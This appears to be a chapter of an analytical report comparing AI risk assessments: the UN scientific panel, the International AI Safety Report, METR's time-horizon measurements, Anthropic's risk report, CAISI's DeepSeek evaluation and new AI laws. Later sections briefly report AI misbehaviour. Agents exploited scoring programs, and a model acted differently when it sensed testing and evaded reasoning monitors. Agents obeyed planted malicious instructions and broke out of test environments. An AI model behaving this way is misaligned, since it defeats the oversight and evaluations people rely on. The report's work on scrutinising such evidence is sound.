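His criticism of the definition is more convincing than his criticism of the report. He himself quotes a passage in which the members attribute harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. They also wrote that private firms decide about training data, safeguards and release, and that 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector. The full report therefore makes the companies' role clear. But officials who draft laws often copy definitions and little else, as the EU's borrowing from the OECD shows, so a few words about who builds these systems would have been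 worth adding to the definition.

### Rules that the panel has to write for itself

Oweke's main concern was procedure. At the IPCC, the plenary of governments decides how authors report, approve and handle conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to both write and apply the rules for a panel of 40 people on several continents who meet mostly online.

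By July the panel had not published a method for choosing topics, weighing evidence or making decisions when members disagree. Tucker and colleagues asked it to publish one, along with records of its deliberations, and to print competing views and use fixed terms for levels of confidence. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had belonged to the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel, so the group was not hostile to it.

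The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from technology, but gave no amounts or conditions. The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had published none of these declarations and called for a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside, but stressed that they had seen no evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Published declarations, like those of the ozone experts, would let readers examine such an allegation themselves.

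Oweke reports that governments did not want to leave the panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI policy. That office nevertheless coordinates it. The UN replies that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN body reviews or approves the findings. The three people who helped with editing and drafting answer to the panel on content.

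### The six questions, side by side

| Question | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel's report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it? | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who wrote it? | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 members, with editorial help from the UN |
| Who could check the data? | Anyone can read the cited studies; developers hold most test records | The same |
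| Who approved the summary? | The writers, under the chair | The panel |
| How did it record dissent? | General disclaimer covering all contributors | Disclaimer that members need not endorse every point |
| Who accepted it? | British and Indian ministers wrote forewords; the United States is not a named nominator | 117 governments approved the members; no government had to accept the findings |

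The third row is the weakest for both. The authors of each report gather existing research, so a sceptic can follow the references, but neither body can open the records underneath them. The Health Effects Institute's team went back to death certificates and questionnaires. The UN panel wrote that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety largely depends on the developers' goodwill. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel then relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about capabilities, without explaining how it had corrected for this. The Safety Report's account of cyberattacks likewise cites security analyses by AI companies. (How companies and outside evaluators make such measurements is a subject of its own.)

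Neither report has passed the test of acceptance used for the older cases, in which opposed parties cite the same finding and bargain from it. The vote on 40 names for the UN panel concerned its membership, not its findings. The ministers' forewords to the Safety Report show only that two governments, one of which runs its secretariat, were glad to be associated with it.

### Do they duplicate each other?

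The UN's claim that its panel fills a gap no other body addresses is true of the panel's standing mandate from all UN members and its attention to development, languages and rights. It is less true of the panel's subjects, because its report and the Safety Report both cover the growth of capabilities, cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control and effects on jobs, and both discuss the evidence dilemma by name.

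A second report can still be useful if it reaches the same findings independently. But Bengio chairs one of these bodies and co-chairs the other, two more people have served on both, and the reports draw on largely the same literature. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. The farming assessment and the World Bank's own study had the opposite problem, because they shared almost no references. The AI reports would check each other best if different people led them and each published its reasons for how it weighed disputed studies.

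Organised labour is represented in neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel. The Safety Report has a section on labour markets, and the economist David Autor was among its informal reviewers, but no union reviewed the draft. The UN describes the panel's members as coming from academia, the private sector, civil society and the technical community. Five UN bodies supplied rapporteurs for the panel's July report, but the International Labour Organization, where unions and employers sit alongside governments, did not. Companies have no formal seats on the panel either, but four of its members work for large American companies, and no union has a comparable connection to it.

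A panel's membership affects what it notices. The UN panel's members called the evidence on jobs uncertain, and Bengio told reporters that such studies take a year or two while AI keeps improving. Even without faster studies, a union could have reported which tasks employers were already handing to machines. Johnson's automation commission included union leaders.

### Keeping up

The Safety Report noted in February that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. That figure was badly out of date by the autumn. The report also estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Five months after the report, the UN panel estimated that conversational AI had more than a billion weekly users, though the two groups may not have counted the same thing.

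If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a figure that is correct on publication will be three to eight times too low a year later. An annual report's estimates of exact capability levels therefore go out of date quickly. Its findings about which measurements to trust, how fast capabilities are changing and what nobody knows can last longer.

Both bodies have adapted to rapid, uncertain progress in AI. The Safety Report opens with developments since the previous edition and describes several paths to 2030, which are meant to help governments plan without knowing how fast AI will advance. The UN panel can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and publish briefs in between. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

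The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an alternative design in which each working group would publish a report on its own area, update it six months later and add special reports on urgent topics. Early versions would be published as drafts. Publishing the September brief as a draft would not have delayed it much, but readers would have known that experts could still correct it, and the panel could have answered its critics in the final version.

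### Independent of governments, or owned by them?

Neither body could work at its present speed under the IPCC's procedure, in which governments approve the summary line by line. Without that step, governments can welcome findings they never agreed to and then ignore them. The United States is the clearest example. It did not have to negotiate the wording of either report, so it can ignore both without going back on anything it agreed to.

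Approval is only a partial remedy, because governments can approve a text without committing themselves to much, as the farming assessment showed. The governments that benefit most from approval are also those that want to weaken the text. For AI, these could include the governments of countries where the leading developers are based.

Ownership soon became an issue again. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance, which also dealt with support for the panel and the dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Britain said it lacked consensus, and the European Union objected that it tried to influence another UN process before talks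 had begun. Japan voted against it although it is one of the panel's donors, which suggests that many opponents were rejecting the resolution rather than the scientists. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate fully in the next dialogue.

The ozone treaty offers a middle course, in which governments set the questions but do not approve their experts' reports. A government that has asked a question finds it harder to call the subject an intrusion. The UN's AI panel mostly chooses its own subjects, and Tucker and colleagues' first objection to the September brief was to its choice of case. If governments at the dialogue asked for two or three specific assessments a year, the panel could still write every word of the answers. It would need rules for refusing loaded questions, and it has not yet published those or most of its other procedures.

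## Reports by AI companies, government testers and outside evaluators

Most of the test records that the Safety Report and the UN panel could not access belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A developer usually publishes its own report with each new model, called a system card, which covers the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue that a particular catastrophe is unlikely enough for the company to go ahead. Government institutes and private research groups also run tests, often with the developer's permission.

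### Who pays and who may publish

A developer pays for the tests in its system card, chooses them and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can check many claims about a public model by using it, but not claims about a model that the company keeps private. They also cannot read any staff survey behind the company's conclusions.

Two government bodies test models at public expense: Britain's AI Security Institute, which also helps to run the Safety Report, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both have relied on voluntary agreements to see models before release, so a developer can refuse. They need no permission to test models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are free to download. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives general results from its private testing. In 2025, for example,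 the institute tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks that normally require ten years of human experience. The report's summary does not name the model, so a rival company or a union could not follow up the result.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit group in Berkeley, California. Donations fund it, and in its *Progress Report* (2025) it sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access to models and free tokens to run them. METR avoids the Health Effects Institute's dependence on industry money, but it still relies on companies for access to their models.

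Epoch AI, another research group, mostly works with public models and other people's published results. In 2025 it learned how much readers care about who funds its work. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI admitted that it should have disclosed this earlier.

| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish | What stays secret |
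|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company | The company | The company | Most test records, internal models, staff surveys |
| AI Security Institute and CAISI | Taxpayers | Developers, unless the weights are public | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Some test questions and many results for individual models |
| METR, public models | Donors; companies give free tokens | Anyone can use the model | METR | Most test tasks, so that developers cannot train on them |
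| METR, company records | Donors | The company | METR, but the company may redact | Whatever the company redacts |
| Epoch AI | Donors and some commissions | Mostly not needed | Epoch AI | Some test questions |

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known number in this field is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so the four hours are not a measure of how long it works alone.

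METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Its staff collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose answers a program can score. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Then they run an AI agent on every task six times and look for runs in which it exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

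Longer tasks are usually harder for the agent, so METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability and β is how steeply its success falls with each doubling of the task's length. At a 50 per cent chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

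Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. These rates are equally far from 50 per cent, so the curve crosses 50 per cent halfway between the two task lengths, counting in doublings. Sixteen hours is four doublings of one hour, and two doublings give a time horizon of four hours. If the long tasks would really have taken people 64 hours, the time horizon doubles to eight hours, even though the agent's results are the same.

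METR has few measured times for long tasks. According to METR (2026), the task set it enlarged in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

### Two figures for one trend

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months for models since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave the same range, four to seven months, in July 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

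The result depends on which models and which tasks METR counts, as its January 2026 figures show:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (scores for the oldest models come from the original set) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Recent models have improved faster, so a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. The new tasks also made the trend steeper, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5, from 2025, by 55 per cent.

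By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models could do nearly every task in the set. The November update added much longer tasks, and public models reached up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. The update covers newer models and harder tasks than the studies behind the panel's range. That range was out of date when it appeared, since half a year earlier METR had estimated about three months for models since 2024.

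With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks become ten times longer over a year. With the panel's range of four to seven months, they become three to eight times longer, so most of the gap between three and ten lies within the panel's own range. Two governments could both cite the United Nations while one plans for tasks three times longer and the other for tasks eight times longer.

METR's figure is also repeated elsewhere. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that it republishes figures taken directly from METR. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the Safety Report. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling, without mentioning that the tasks were mostly software. A minister who saw the figure in all these places might think that four groups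 had found the same thing, but it came from one set of measurements.

The AI Security Institute separately found that the length of cyber tasks that models can finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. This supports rapid growth, though at a slower rate, in a narrower field and over an earlier period.

### The critics and METR's answer

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, disputed METR's statistics after reanalysing its data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. They proposed a better curve but did not challenge the exponential growth.

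*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times people took to complete METR's tasks. METR counts only successful attempts, so a task on which several people gave up can look shorter than it is. Including the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data.

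Others doubt what the number means. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic, even though people share the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the workforce. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so nobody can strictly say that ability itself is growing exponentially. Epoch AI also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result.

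Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons he inferred from the trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He added error by estimating the models' horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's own measurements, and some tasks that employees tried may have been impossible for anyone. These errors would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap. The companies also chose which data to release.

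METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote. In January it published a list of the method's limits, written by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026). METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The author wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Real work is also messier than a test, and METR's researchers had found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program scored it.

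He still defended the trend, arguing that the aim had been to estimate the slope, and that an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon matters little when horizons differ by a factor of thousands. That is a good defence of the slope, but it doesn't justify how people use the chart. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, but most people who repeat a number leave out its interval.

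In November METR also tested work that no program can score. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the sceptics who helped write the Safety Report, welcomed the broader tests. METR and its critics still disagree about how fast AI will change real work, but they now largely agree about what the chart measures.

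### A risk report and its reviewer

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that concluded there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests that those tests could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

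METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the reviewers saw the survey questions, some results of the company's monitoring for faster research, and an internal review of the report. They also drew on an earlier review of Anthropic's work, for which they had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. When five employees first gave answers suggesting that the model might be close to the threshold, Anthropic followed up with them, but METR received only summaries of those conversations.

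The reviewers objected mainly to the survey. The most sceptical answer available was that the model had less than a 50 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent and one who thought it was 45 per cent would tick the same box, so 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. Employees could also tell from the title and wording that the company was using the survey to rule the danger out, and Anthropic then questioned only those whose answers pointed to more risk. METR also thought the report had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

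Anthropic also mistakenly wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, when one of them had never directly answered the question.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. In its summary, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. Lewis's group had similarly accepted part of the Reactor Safety Study but rejected the support for its headline figure.

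METR prepared two versions of its review. The first assessed the report as Anthropic had published it. The second assumed that Anthropic would correct the account of the survey, and dropped one significant objection and one minor one. It kept the same verdict and the criticisms of the survey's design. In response to the review, Anthropic promised a factual correction but did not change its conclusion or, in METR's view, supply the missing evidence.

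Anthropic could have redacted sensitive information from METR's review and, because the arrangement was a pilot, could have vetoed the review entirely, but it did neither. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. But METR has acknowledged that its review methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

### Access without disclosure

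For its next study of Anthropic, METR used much more internal information to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It drew on data about training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems with less and less human help.

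METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check it. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is both a safety and a commercial argument. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

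Outsiders had to decide how far to trust METR. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted the conclusions and supported a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Naam called the redactions irresponsible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had told investors it might soon meet that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version either. The team that checked the air pollution studies also worked with confidential records, but it could publish all its methods and findings, while METR could publish its findings without the main reasons for them.

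### An American test of Chinese models

Government testers face a different suspicion, that they favour their own country's companies. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

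Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The open-source developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the agency had turned the ordinary weaknesses of an open model into a national security scare, and had found no hidden malicious code. Critics also pointed out that the White House's AI plan that July had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line, but CAISI had not been told to do the same study of American models. An agency can run every test properly and still produce a one-sided report if its sponsor chooses the questions.

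The best reply to the charge is that outsiders can repeat some of the agency's tests. CAISI used DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone can download, and one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore repeat the public tests and publish a different answer, though it could not repeat the private tests that CAISI had built itself. The figures on safeguards and hijacking are also more useful to a company choosing a model than the count of political narratives, since a bank in Jakarta has the same reason as a bank in Ohio to worry about an agent that obeys planted instructions.

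### When the tests themselves mislead

Even an independent tester can get a wrong answer if the model behaves differently during the test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). METR had the unredacted text, which is more access than most reviewers get. According to PulseAugur, one of its main concerns was still that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence that it was well behaved.

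OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. It also reported that in some tests the model was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, but they are a reason to have less confidence in the good results on the same card.

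Judging safety research is hard for both people and AI models. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and compared the choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers estimated that a human expert would agree with the experts 77 per cent of the time, so qualified people would disagree on nearly one pair in four. A company could not easily hand the job of reviewing its safety work to a model, and a reviewing organisation's verdict would depend partly on which experts it had hired.

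In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose replacing scattered tests with a method closer to the fault trees of nuclear engineering. They argue that current methods test selected dangers and leave their assumptions unwritten. Assessors would instead trace each path from a model's abilities to a harm and estimate its likelihood within broad bands, not as a single number. The researchers recognise that a reactor has pumps and valves with known failure rates, while nobody can divide a neural network into parts in that way. Their method would make disagreements easier to find, but it would not supply the missing failure rates.

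### What the law requires

Until 2026 nearly all of this was voluntary. Four laws have begun to change that:

| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual independent audit |
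| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and document models for regulators | The Commission can evaluate models itself |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect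 AI models* (2026).

California's law also lets companies remove trade secrets or security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These rules resemble the terms METR negotiated for its November study, except that the state can enforce them.

Companies have disagreed about these rules. Anthropic endorsed the California law before it passed. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty. The code sets out how a developer can comply and calls for outside evaluators in many cases. In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main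 bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Labour's clearest intervention came in 2024, when SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. He vetoed it, and the law he signed a year later left the audits out. The laws now in force focus on catastrophic harm, so unions will learn little from the required reports about which jobs a model can do.

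On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. The investigations would test the limits of the EU's powers, because some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could leave a company's internal testing outside the Commission's reach.

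Illinois has until 2028 to decide what its auditors may see. An auditor with the access METR had in April would have read a summary of what the five Anthropic employees said when the company followed up with them, but could not have questioned them.
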